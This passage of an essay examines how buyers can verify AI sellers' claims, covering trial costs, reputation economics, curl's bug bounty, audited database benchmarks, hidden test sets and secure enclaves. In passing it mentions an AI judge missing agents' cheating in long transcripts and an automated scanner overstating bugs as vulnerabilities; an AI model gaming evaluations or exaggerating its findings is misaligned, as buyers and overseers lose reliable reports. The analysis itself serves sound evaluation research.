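Giving both agents the same tasks makes the trial smaller. *V* is then the share of tasks on which exactly one agent succeeds, minus *d*². If that share is 30%, the buyer needs about 230 tasks, and if it is 20%, about 150. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so using the same tasks shrinks the trial without extra work. Repeating tasks can also help. In one of the paper's examples, running 198 questions ten times each instead of once cuts the smallest gap a tester can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

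Tasks that are very similar add less information. Miller found that the margin of error on one reading test tripled when he accounted for the many questions that shared a passage. A buyer who takes every task from one program has the same problem, unless the agent will only work on that program.

It's hard to know in advance whether testing on part of a benchmark will be enough. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how much of each benchmark was needed to usually pick the same winner as the full benchmark, with at most a quarter of comparisons left undecided. AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, required 15% of its tasks, while SWE-bench Verified required 90%.

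Buyers can often accept weaker evidence than researchers can, because they have to choose something anyway. With 50 shared tasks and the 30% figure above, a buyer who picks the agent with the higher score will choose the better one about 90% of the time.

### What a trial costs

Running the agents is now quite cheap. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks in web applications such as email and accounting. The full set cost $386 with Claude Code and Opus 5.5, and $166 with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-6.1 Sol. Grading by an AI judge added less than $4 per agent. At those rates, running both agents on 356 tasks each would cost about $660, including grading. Both agents succeeded on 62.3% of the tasks, so a buyer who could use either would have good reason to choose Codex, which cost less than half as much.

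Other kinds of work can cost far less or far more. The cheapest benchmark in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) cost $13 per evaluation on average, while its researchers skipped one run they expected to cost about $20,000.

People's time usually costs more than the computing. The table below shows the cost of testing two agents on the same 230 tasks, at the prices in *WebArena-Pro*. It assumes an employee costs $100 an hour and takes an hour to write a task and ten minutes to grade a result. The figure for AI-written tasks, $1 to $10 per usable task, comes from *EnactToM* (2026), a test of how well agents reason about each other's knowledge. Business tasks could cost more to generate.

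| Part of the trial | Employees write and grade | AI writes and grades |
|---|---|---|
| Running both agents | $420 | $420 |
| Writing 230 tasks | $23,000 | Up to $2,300 |
| Grading 460 results | $7,700 | About $6 |
| Total | About $31,000 | Up to about $2,700 |

A company with good records can save most of the cost of writing tests by reusing finished work, such as old bug reports with known fixes. If the records are private, sellers also can't have trained their models on them.

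A trial's value depends mainly on how much the buyer will use the product. Suppose each extra success is worth $5. For a firm with 100,000 tasks a year, an agent with a success rate ten percentage points higher is worth $50,000 more. Choosing at random gives the firm a 50% chance of getting the better agent, and the 50-task trial raises that to 90%, so the trial is worth about $20,000. For a business with 2,000 tasks a year, the same trial is worth only $400. With AI-written tasks it could cost about $590, so the small business would do better to pick one agent and see how well it works in use.

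Trials also go out of date. Databricks has counted roughly one new flagship model a week since May 2026, according to Le Fil IA. Once a firm has its 230 tasks, testing another model priced like Opus 5.5 costs about $300. Testing one every week would cost about $15,000 a year, a minor expense for a bank but not for a shop with five employees.

### When other buyers do the testing

Buyers who test can protect those who don't, because sellers lose sales when customers catch them faking. In the earlier dollar example, suppose gaming is free and tools that pass sell for $70, the lowest price that keeps good sellers in the market. A seller with a bad tool can offer it honestly for $20 and earn $10 from every customer. Faking a pass raises the profit to $60 per customer, but only from those who don't test. Faking is therefore more profitable than selling honestly until five in six customers test,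 which is a large share. If gaming costs the seller $25 per prospective customer, that threshold falls to about 42%.

Thousands of buyers can use one set of published test results, such as the Ruby on Rails project's, so fewer buyers need to run their own tests. Small buyers can also look at what others use. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access hundreds of AI models, publishes each model's daily usage. But when a firm pays for a trial and publishes the results, some of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors, so firms will probably test and publish less than would be best for buyers as a whole.

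### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make this shortage of checking central to a much broader argument. They expect the cost of getting AI to do a task to fall much faster than the cost of verifying the result, so that firms deploy more and more work that nobody has properly checked. In their simplified model,

cost to automate = difficulty / computing power

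cost to verify = wage × time until errors show / experience.

Errors show up within milliseconds in code that won't compile, but take years to show up in a business strategy. Experience makes checking less expensive because an expert can foresee some failures without waiting for them to happen. A firm automates a task if that costs less than paying a person to do it, and checks the output if it can afford to.

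| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone" | "Runaway Risk Zone" |
| Expensive to automate | "Human Artisan Zone" | "Pure Tacit Zone" |

Suppose AI can cheaply do 30% of tasks, people can afford to check 40%, and whether AI can do a task is unrelated to whether people can check it. Then 18% of tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. If computing power doubles and AI can cheaply do 60%, that share doubles to 36%, even though checking has become no harder.

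Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to get harder. As AI takes over routine work, fewer junior employees will gain the experience they need to become expert checkers. The experts who remain will produce corrections that help train the AI that replaces them. Each firm pays for its own checking while others share the benefit, so firms check too little. Buyers then can't tell carefully verified work from reckless work, creating what the paper calls a "lemons market for agentic labor".

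Much of this conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, more computing power lowers the cost of automation but has no direct effect on the cost of verification, so the gap between them largely follows from that assumption. The model also takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, although a firm that suffered expensive failures would presumably spend more on checking. The economists only sketch the lemons market, in an extension to the model, and they haven't measured how likely it is.

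### Can AI do the checking?

AI can also make technical claims cheaper to check. In *WebArena-Pro*, the AI judge cost about 1% as much as running Claude Code and 2% as much as running Codex. Kerboua and colleagues chose a small open-weight model as the judge because it agreed with human graders nearly as well as more expensive models did. BenchJack used an AI agent to find flaws that benchmark designers had missed.

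Catalini and colleagues call this reply an illusion, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. Suppose an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong. If a checker misses a fifth of the errors, independently of the agent, 2% of tasks end up with an undetected error. If the checker is blind to half of the errors and misses a fifth of the rest, 6% do. Adding a second independent checker lowers the 2% to 0.4%, but adding a second checker with the same blind spot lowers the 6% only to 5.2%.

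The economists assume that shared blind spots are a severe problem, but their paper doesn't estimate how common they are. A buyer can reduce the risk by using a checker from another developer, as Kerboua and colleagues did with Claude and GPT agents. Models trained on much of the same text may still make some of the same mistakes, though. Buyers can also have people grade a sample and use those grades to correct for the checker's errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a method for doing this to check whether a failure rate is below some limit.

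The evidence so far supports using AI checkers where the right result is clear. In *WebArena-Pro*, simple programs first settled many of the cases, for example by checking a database for a booking, and the AI judge used criteria that people had written for each task. Open-ended checking is less reliable. In the Dreadnode study, the AI judge tended to miss cheating in long transcripts. A faster checker also can do little to catch faults that take months to appear. AI therefore helps most with claims that buyers could already test, and least with credence claims such as security.

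### How easily buyers switch

Buyers who discover that a claim was false can protect themselves by switching, and many switch quickly. Le Fil IA reports that Claude Opus 5.5's share of proprietary-model usage on Databricks' gateway rose from 7.2% to 38% in six weeks in autumn 2026. Claude Fable 5.1's share fell from 5.5% to 0.6%, although it had the best score on Databricks' coding benchmark, 96%. It also cost $7.47 per task, so its customers evidently considered more than the score. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of US card payments which found that consumers often switch or cancel AI subscriptions.

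Many buyers use several models at once, which makes comparison easier. The software company F5 found that organisations use seven on average, according to International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) also found use of several models in four popular coding and chat apps on OpenRouter, where new models reached a stable level of use within weeks.

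Fradkin also found that buyers don't simply follow benchmarks. In the spring of 2025, people used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude cost more than twice as much per input token and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark where Gemini scored 72.9%. Users may have noticed qualities that the benchmark missed, or they may have liked the brand or had tools built around Claude. Google also limited how much people could use its model at first, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

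Switching is much harder once a company has built a product around a model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of companies with at least 100 employees, in which 47% had replaced the model in a working system within the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% more than a month, and only 13% almost none.

These costs determine how much a false claim can earn. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for a tool worth $20, and an honest seller offers fair value. If the customer notices after one month and can switch for nothing, the false claim has earned the seller $80. If switching would cost $400, the seller can keep the customer by cutting the price, as long as the remaining overcharge comes to less than $400 in total. The most the claim can earn is therefore about

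monthly overcharge × months until the customer notices + cost of switching,

or $480 in this case. Easy switching removes the last term. It may also make customers readier to try whichever model has just topped a leaderboard, so a seller with a false score could earn less from each customer but attract more of them.

Being able to switch doesn't help customers who haven't noticed a problem. If a security flaw goes unnoticed for two years, the same overcharge adds up to $1,920, even if the customer could have left at any time for free.

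## Can reputation and money at stake keep sellers honest?

Reputation can keep a seller honest if customers eventually discover false claims and the seller expects to be in business long enough to care. Sellers who plan to leave soon, or who can come back under another name, have much less to lose. Warranties, payment by results, deposits and fees can put money at stake for them. But most of these need someone to decide whether a product worked, and some shut out honest newcomers who are short of cash.

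### What a false claim puts at risk

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would stop a firm from cheating its customers if no court enforced its promises. Their answer was the profit from future sales. Suppose a seller earns a profit of *m* in each period, and a dollar of profit in the next period is worth *D* dollars today. *D* is less than 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the seller may not survive that long. If customers catch the seller in a false claim and never come back, it loses

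*D* × *m* + *D*² × *m* + … = *D* × *m* / (1 − *D*).

If customers have a chance *d* of catching it, honesty pays as long as the gain from the false claim is at most

*d* × *D* × *m* / (1 − *D*).

With *m* = 10 and *d* = 0.2, an established firm with *D* = 0.97 would resist gains of up to about 65, more than six periods' profit. A short-lived seller with *D* = 0.7 would resist only about 4.7. A growing firm has more future profit to lose, so if the short-lived seller's profit grew by 20% a period, its limit would rise to 10.5.

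Klein and Leffler assume that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats loses all of them at once. Even then, firms will cheat if competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, because they have no profit to lose. Buyers who want quality have to pay extra, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

In the dollar example, a seller that substitutes a $10 tool for a $70 one saves $60 per sale. The table shows the lowest price that would keep a seller honest if it makes one sale per period and earns nothing after customers catch it cheating.

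| Seller | Customers always find out | Customers find out one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Established (*D* = 0.97) | $72 | $79 |
| Short-lived (*D* = 0.7) | $96 | $199 |

Buyers value a good tool at only $100, so they can't pay the short-lived seller enough to keep it honest unless they are very likely to discover cheating.

Slow discovery also raises the price needed to keep a seller honest, as Shapiro (1983) showed in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives a formula for the effect of the delay. Suppose each period is a month and customers always discover poor quality eventually. The established firm then needs a price of $72 to stay honest if discovery takes a month, $96 if it takes a year and $135 if it takes two years. If a security flaw takes two years to show, reputation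 alone can't keep even this firm honest at a price buyers would pay.

Klein and Leffler treat spending on a brand as collateral, since a firm can't recover what it spent on advertising or a logo if its customers leave. Buyers therefore have some reason to trust a heavily advertised product, even when the advertisements contain no useful information.

Reputation stops keeping a seller honest if everyone knows when the seller will close. The seller will cheat on its last sale, so customers won't pay for quality then. That leaves the seller no reason to be honest on the sale before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Uncertainty about the closing date can prevent this, but a start-up that knows it has two months of cash left may have a better idea of the date than its customers do.

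### Sellers who can change their names

Klein and Leffler also assumed that a firm caught cheating can't start again in the same industry under a new name, but online it often can. It then loses only the cost of building up the new name. If that cost is 30, the established firm that resisted a gain of 65 from cheating will now resist a gain of only about 6.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large group of people who meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the record attached to a name. If names are permanent, people cooperate because others will punish cheating in the next round. If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so established members have to treat all newcomers badly enough to discourage people from cheating and starting again. Newcomers have to cooperate even though established members sometimes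 cheat them.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better than dues when the group is large and people occasionally make mistakes. If newcomers replace a tenth of the members each round, the dues reduce the average payoff by about 5% compared with full cooperation. If they replace a fifth, the loss is about 11%.

Shapiro assumed that new firms must first sell at the price of the worst product, and that their later profits make up for this early loss. In the dollar example, an honest but unknown developer with a good tool sells it for $20 and loses $50 on each sale. If trusted sellers charge $79 and every seller makes one sale a month, the developer can recover the loss if customers recognise the tool's quality within five months. If they take six, entering the market isn't worthwhile.

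Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to make names permanent without revealing who people are. A trusted intermediary would give each person a single pseudonym for a given marketplace, using encryption so that even the intermediary couldn't tell whose it was. People could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust anyone who did. This might work for individual developers but would be harder to apply to companies, since one person can set up several.

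Large AI developers can't shed a bad reputation so easily. Meta's switch to the name Muse didn't make the press forget Llama 4.

### Are established brands gaining?

If buyers stop believing scores, they will probably turn to sellers they already know. The closest evidence comes from hiring, where employers gave more weight to work histories when cover letters lost value. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers, but they didn't measure whether newcomers lost work.

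Three companies share 77% of business AI use in Menlo Ventures' survey, but that concentration may not come from reputation. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a few companies could compete even if every benchmark were perfect. The rapid switching on Databricks' gateway doesn't show that brands are weak, because the model that gained most and the one that lost most of its share both came from Anthropic.

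Concentration can also mean that reputation is working. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) found that high-quality firms have more customers, even when people judge quality imperfectly after use, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied. More worryingly, Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, argues that a firm with a monopoly on one product can use its reputation to enter other markets. Because the monopolist has more to lose, customers believe its quality claims at a lower price than a smaller competitor would have to charge to be believed. Customers may benefit from this, but a specialist with an equally good product could still lose the market.

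To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare known and unknown developers with equally good products, before and after buyers lost faith in a benchmark. Nobody seems to have done this for AI or software.

### Warranties

A warranty costs a bad seller more than a good one because the bad seller's product fails more often. In the dollar example, a signal that works on its own has to cost a bad seller at least $80 a sale and a good seller at most $30. Suppose 80% of bad tools fail and 10% of good ones do. A promise to pay the buyer $150 after a failure would cost a bad seller $120 a sale on average and a good seller $15. Any payout from $100 to $300 would work.

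The range disappears quickly when buyer and seller disagree about what counts as a failure. If only half the buyers of failed bad tools can prove their case, and unjustified complaints double the payments on good tools, bad sellers would pay on 40% of sales and good sellers on 20%. A promise large enough to cost a bad seller $80 would then cost a good seller $40, more than its profit.

Warranties also tend to cover too little. Shapiro's example is a washing machine that the customer expects to last ten years but that is guaranteed for only one. Klein and Leffler point out that writing a precise promise and enforcing it in court are expensive, so customers may still rely on the seller's reputation when they trust a warranty. A warranty is therefore worth little if the developer offering it will be gone next year.

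An insurer can stand behind a small company's promise. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The insurer then has to judge how well the tool should have performed.

### Payment by result

A seller can go further and charge only when its product succeeds. Suppose each attempt costs an AI agent's developer 50 cents and the customer pays $1 per success. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time earns 30 cents per attempt, while one that succeeds 30% of the time loses 20 cents. A gamed benchmark score would bring the weaker agent more customers, but its developer would lose money on them.

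This kind of pricing has spread furthest in customer service, where there are many tasks and most are short. In 2025 Intercom charged $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. Sierra, which makes similar agents, charged for agreed results, such as resolving a complaint or persuading a customer not to cancel. If the agent failed, Sierra usually charged nothing.

Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer said the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. Some customers who leave are satisfied, but others have given up. If Fin solved the problem in 50 of 100 conversations and another 20 customers gave up, Intercom could charge $69.30 instead of $49.50. The definition of success has become a benchmark, and the seller has a new reason to game it, for instance by making it harder to reach a person.

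When sellers are paid by result, buyers can cheat too, by denying that a result came from the seller's product. Even when everyone is honest, the seller must pay for the computing before it earns anything, which is easier for a large company than for two people with a good agent and no savings. Payment by result also works poorly for security, where a year without a break-in may mean that the product worked or that nobody attacked.

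### Deposits and fees

A seller can instead put down a deposit that it forfeits if caught cheating. With a one-in-five chance of detection, a $400 deposit per sale would cost a cheat $80 on average. An honest seller gets the deposit back and loses only the use of the money. At 3% a month, that loss comes to $12 for one month and $36 for three, so holding the deposit for long would drive good sellers out. A developer with a hundred customers would also need $40,000 in cash.

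With a deposit, someone has to decide who forfeits it, and Friedman and Resnick note that people online often distrust any central authority. An entry fee requires no such decision. Honest people who keep one name pay a small fee once, while cheats have to pay it again each time they change names.

Fees work badly when some people are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a dollar matters a hundred times as much to poor members as to rich ones. A fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating would keep the poor out.

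### The end of curl's bug bounty

The free program curl, which moves data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000, and sending a report was free. The reporters were selling a technical claim, that curl was insecure, which the maintainers had to check.

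Curl's bug bounty worked well for about five years. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), by curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Over 15% of reports used to be real, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Stenberg (2025) says in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the seven-person security team was receiving three or four reports a week.

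AI had made it possible to write false reports with almost no effort, while the prizes stayed the same. If a made-up report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $500, it is worth 50 cents to the sender on average. Nobody would spend an evening on that, but someone might write a single prompt for it. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report from May 2025 that included convincing but fake output from a debugging tool and described a faulty function that didn't exist.

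Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. In *Re: A future off HackerOne?*, a message to curl's mailing list, Monnerat (2025) pointed out that people with a bad record on HackerOne, which handled the reports, could easily start again from zero. He suggested considering reports only from people with a good record. This would have put newcomers at a disadvantage until they built one, as in Friedman and Resnick's model, but HackerOne had no setting for it.

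curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub. By late February the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", according to *curl security moves again* (2026). In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. But the share that described real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Together these figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities per week as in 2025.

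Removing the bounty probably discouraged some people from sending junk, but it can't explain the whole improvement. Almost everyone was still using AI to write reports, and the AI tools had become better at finding real flaws. Bounties don't always bring a surge in reports, either. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports, but had seen no meaningful increase while curl's numbers rose sharply. A developer at one of Stenberg's talks said reports to their project had risen by 600%, although it had never offered a bounty.

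Many people suggested that curl charge for reports instead. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed a $10 fee, with a $20 reward for each real flaw. If one report in six is real, the average reporter would pay $60 in fees for every $20 earned. Good researchers would do better than average, but someone unsure about a suspected flaw would have reason not to report it. Stenberg rejected fees partly because they would exclude some people with real findings and because international payments and refunds would create more work.

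A fee might have stopped the junk reports of 2025, but it would have done less about the many mostly accurate reports that followed. More than one was arriving each day by May, according to *The pressure*. Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), estimate that each takes hours to days to assess. They also quote a security company's example of an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 in engineers' time to review.

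The curl team resorted to rationing. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, though paying customers kept their support. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) says that no new customers signed up, so companies that used curl either weren't worried or weren't willing to pay. In October, after several days of about ten reports a day, the team made all but the most serious ones public so that others could help, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The team also limited each contributor to two open proposed code changes at a time, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October.

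By then curl's main problem was the volume of reports, though reporters still exaggerated. In November an automated scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, while 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining claim was the reverse of the truth, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Anthropic had a reputation to protect and no prize to win, but its scanner still labelled bugs as vulnerabilities. Stenberg praised the quality of the reports and added that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

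## How can a technical claim be verified without trusting the seller?

A buyer who distrusts a seller can rely on questions the seller hasn't seen, an outsider who runs the test, or a proof that a computer can check. Proofs give the most certainty, but only for narrow claims, such as which model produced a score or whether a theorem is true. The other methods block only some kinds of cheating, so testers often combine them.

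### How databases got their auditors

Database companies fought over benchmarks decades before AI companies did. In 1983 David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. By DeWitt's account, Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, phoned the chairman of DeWitt's department and demanded that he fire DeWitt. Oracle and other sellers later wrote licences that forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission.

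In 1985 Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Tandem, and two dozen colleagues proposed a common test called DebitCredit. It counted how many bank transactions a system could handle per second while simulated tellers waited at their terminals. Nobody checked the results. Many sellers made the test much easier by leaving out the terminals and the network, then advertised the higher figure.

The industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to found the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988, and its first benchmark, TPC-A, followed a year later. Sellers had to publish the full setup in enough detail for a rival to repeat the run. They also had to publish the price of the whole system, including five years of maintenance. The council at first recommended an independent audit and later required one. A certified auditor must now approve each result before the seller can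 publish it, and competitors then have 60 days to challenge it.

These rules largely stopped sellers from running an easier test under the same name, but sellers could still build products to suit the test. In 1993 the consultancy Standish Group accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database solely to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that no rule forbade this. The council banned such "benchmark specials" the same year, and Oracle withdrew its TPC-A results.

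A benchmark can also stop being useful even when every result is honest. TPC-D measured how fast a database answered long business queries, and sellers knew roughly what the queries would be. By 1999, databases could compute many of the answers beforehand and store them, so the Transaction Processing Performance Council had to replace the benchmark.

An audit also doesn't cover everything a seller goes on to say. In November 2021, Databricks announced an audited record on a later benchmark, TPC-DS. For the comparison that mattered most to customers, with Snowflake, it cited an unaudited test by researchers in Barcelona, in which Databricks' product was 2.7 times as fast. Snowflake replied that its own run of the test took less than half the time the researchers had measured.

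Audited runs could be expensive. Oracle set a record in 2010 on a system priced at about $30 million. Most AI tests cost far less because the tester only needs access to a model.

### Tests that someone else runs

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, and Artificial Analysis run their own tests on models instead of collecting sellers' figures. This avoids the mismatched settings that Marie found in launch announcements. The cost per buyer is small when many buyers share it.

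The tester still has to choose a setup, which can affect the score. ARC Prize verified two very different scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The tester also usually reaches the model through the seller's interface, so a seller that recognised the tester's account could provide a stronger model, or more computing time, than customers get. Testers can make this harder by buying access anonymously and repeating some tests months later.

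NIST tests face recognition software without having to trust the seller. Companies hand over their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it keeps secret, often even after the test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues call this the gold standard for face recognition. The developer of a leading AI model is much less likely to hand it over, because anyone with a copy could run it without paying.

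### How hidden questions leak

A hidden test set prevents a seller from training on the questions in advance. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones. But a question stays hidden only until the tester sends it to the model. Truong and colleagues point out that a student who takes the SAT, the American college admission test, can remember only a little of it, while an AI company can store every question sent through its interface. The company may then train its next model on those questions, perhaps without meaning to.

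ARC Prize kept two hidden sets of its earlier puzzles. It used one to test commercial models over the internet, accepting that their developers might see it, and saved the other for contest entries that ran offline. Scale AI goes further on its private SEAL leaderboards and blocks models that may already have seen the questions.

Scores also leak information, even if the seller never sees an answer. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports only each entry's total. An entrant with no skill could submit 100 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scores below half, and then submit the majority answer to each question. That final entry would get about 60% right, or about 79% if the entrant started with 1,000 random sets. To limit this, organisers can cap the number of entries or, as Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, report a new score only when it clearly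 beats the entrant's previous best. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, bases its final rankings on a part of the test for which entrants have received no scores.

A seller can also game a hidden test without learning any particular question, if it knows what kinds of task to expect. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a tester and a developer, each of whom knows only some of the tasks that matter to users. If the tester publishes a fixed list, the developer does best by training for that list and neglecting the rest. Drawing tasks at random and keeping them secret makes it best for the developer to improve wherever it thinks a task might come from. A developer that overestimates what the tester knows may even work on skills the tester has never thought of.

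Unfortunately, a test with few tasks gives noisy scores, and a test with many tasks reveals more about what the tester likes to ask. Suppose there are 400 possible tasks and a model passes about half. With 10 tasks per round, the score is typically off by about 16 percentage points. With 40, the error is about half as large. In the model, the most that users can lose from the developer's narrow training grows in proportion to

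*kt* / (*kt* + *N*),

where *k* is the number of tasks per round, *t* the number of rounds so far and *N* the number of possible tasks. With 10 tasks per round, this limit reaches 20% of its maximum after ten rounds and 71% after a hundred. With 40, it reaches 50% and 91%.

The tester can stop the limit from rising by changing the test. If the tester shifts a tenth of the test each round towards previously neglected needs, what the developer learned earlier goes out of date, and the limit stays near its ten-round level. Truong and colleagues also simulated 200 rounds using questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, with a tester who knew about only four of eight relevant skills. Harm to users kept growing if the tester never corrected the test, and it grew faster when the tester revealed more tasks. With corrections, harm rose at first and then fell.

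Testers can learn about neglected needs from users' complaints, but adding tests is slow. Stanford's HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year. Many benchmark makers publish every task and rarely update them, which combines the two worst choices in the model.

Keeping a test secret also makes its bad questions harder to find. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified partly because anyone could read the tasks. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, as the makers of the SAT do.

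### An exam hall for AI

With a hidden test, buyers have to trust the tester instead of the seller. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system in which testers check one another. PeerBench relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the file from its fingerprint.

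Each testing round lasts about a month. Every tester writes a private test and publishes its fingerprint, so others can detect any later change to the questions. The tester then runs all registered models on the test and publishes fingerprints of their answers. A public source of random numbers selects some questions, which the tester must reveal so others can repeat that part of the test. When the round ends, testers publish everything and never reuse the questions. A dishonest tester can lose a deposit.

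If a tester falsified the results on 10 of 100 questions and had to reveal 20 at random, those 20 would include at least one false result about 90% of the time. Only models released before the testers wrote the questions can take part, so developers have little chance to train on them. Developers also can't hide a bad score, because they have to register before the round begins.

A tester could still pass the questions to a favoured developer before that deadline. Wohnig and colleagues expect other testers to notice if a model does suspiciously well on one person's test, but they leave a scoring system that resists collusion to future work. Single-use questions are also expensive. A tester who needed 230 of them would pay the $23,000 from the earlier example every month. PeerBench exists only as a prototype, and its designers intend it to supplement open benchmarks, which researchers would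 still need to find and fix errors.

### Publishing the working

Sellers and benchmark designers could also publish enough detail for outsiders to find the faults in a score. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, how they checked for leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks were cleaner than others, the leaderboard would also show a separate score for those tasks.

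OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI didn't publish which tasks it had judged broken, so nobody else could exclude them and recalculate the scores.

Two models with the same score could differ widely on the sound tasks. Suppose both score 80%, and 30% of the tasks are broken. If one model passes 60% of the broken tasks, it must have passed about 89% of the sound ones. If the other has memorised more of the official fixes and passes 95% of the broken tasks, it passed only about 74% of the sound ones.

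Ganhotra wants the same disclosure for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test but didn't describe how it had chosen or checked the tasks, or give results for other companies' models.

An audit trail is easy to publish if the tester has already done the review, but a dishonest seller can leave things out, and somebody has to read it, which may not happen for years. SPEC, which publishes processor benchmarks, requires detailed reports of how sellers obtained their results. In 2024 it marked more than 2,600 results for Intel systems as invalid because Intel's compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, contained an optimisation aimed at one of the tests. SPEC could identify the affected results because the reports listed the compiler versions.

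### Proving which model ran

An audit trail can't show that the model in the report is the one that took the test. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can. It is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read or alter. A benchmark run inside one would go like this:

1. The tester publishes the harness, and the seller publishes a fingerprint of the model.
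2. The computer loads both, along with the hidden questions, into the enclave.
3. The chip takes fingerprints of the software it has loaded and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs the score.
5. Readers check the signatures and compare the fingerprints with the published ones.

The seller doesn't have to show the tester the model or see the tester's questions, so the questions can't leak through interfaces that log them. Customers could later ask for the same fingerprint when they use the model, which would have exposed the difference between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick.

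*Attestable Audits* (2025) tested the idea on ordinary processors. Running a small model this way cost about 22 times as much as on the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI, and was 100 times slower. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers used a compressed version, which scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 54.6% for the uncompressed one. The signed score was therefore accurate only for the compressed model.

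GPUs now have enclaves too, and the performance loss has fallen sharply. On Nvidia's H100, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in text processed per second, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of 1–3% with good settings and 30–40% with standard ones. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in a low figure. If costs rise with running time, a $386 test would cost about $12 more at a 3% loss and about $100 more at 21%.

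Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which the attacker takes over the operating system and places a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. A seller that runs the test in its own data centre has this access, so someone else should own the machine. Cloud companies already rent out computers with enclaves, mainly to customers who want to keep their data private.

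### Proof without a special chip

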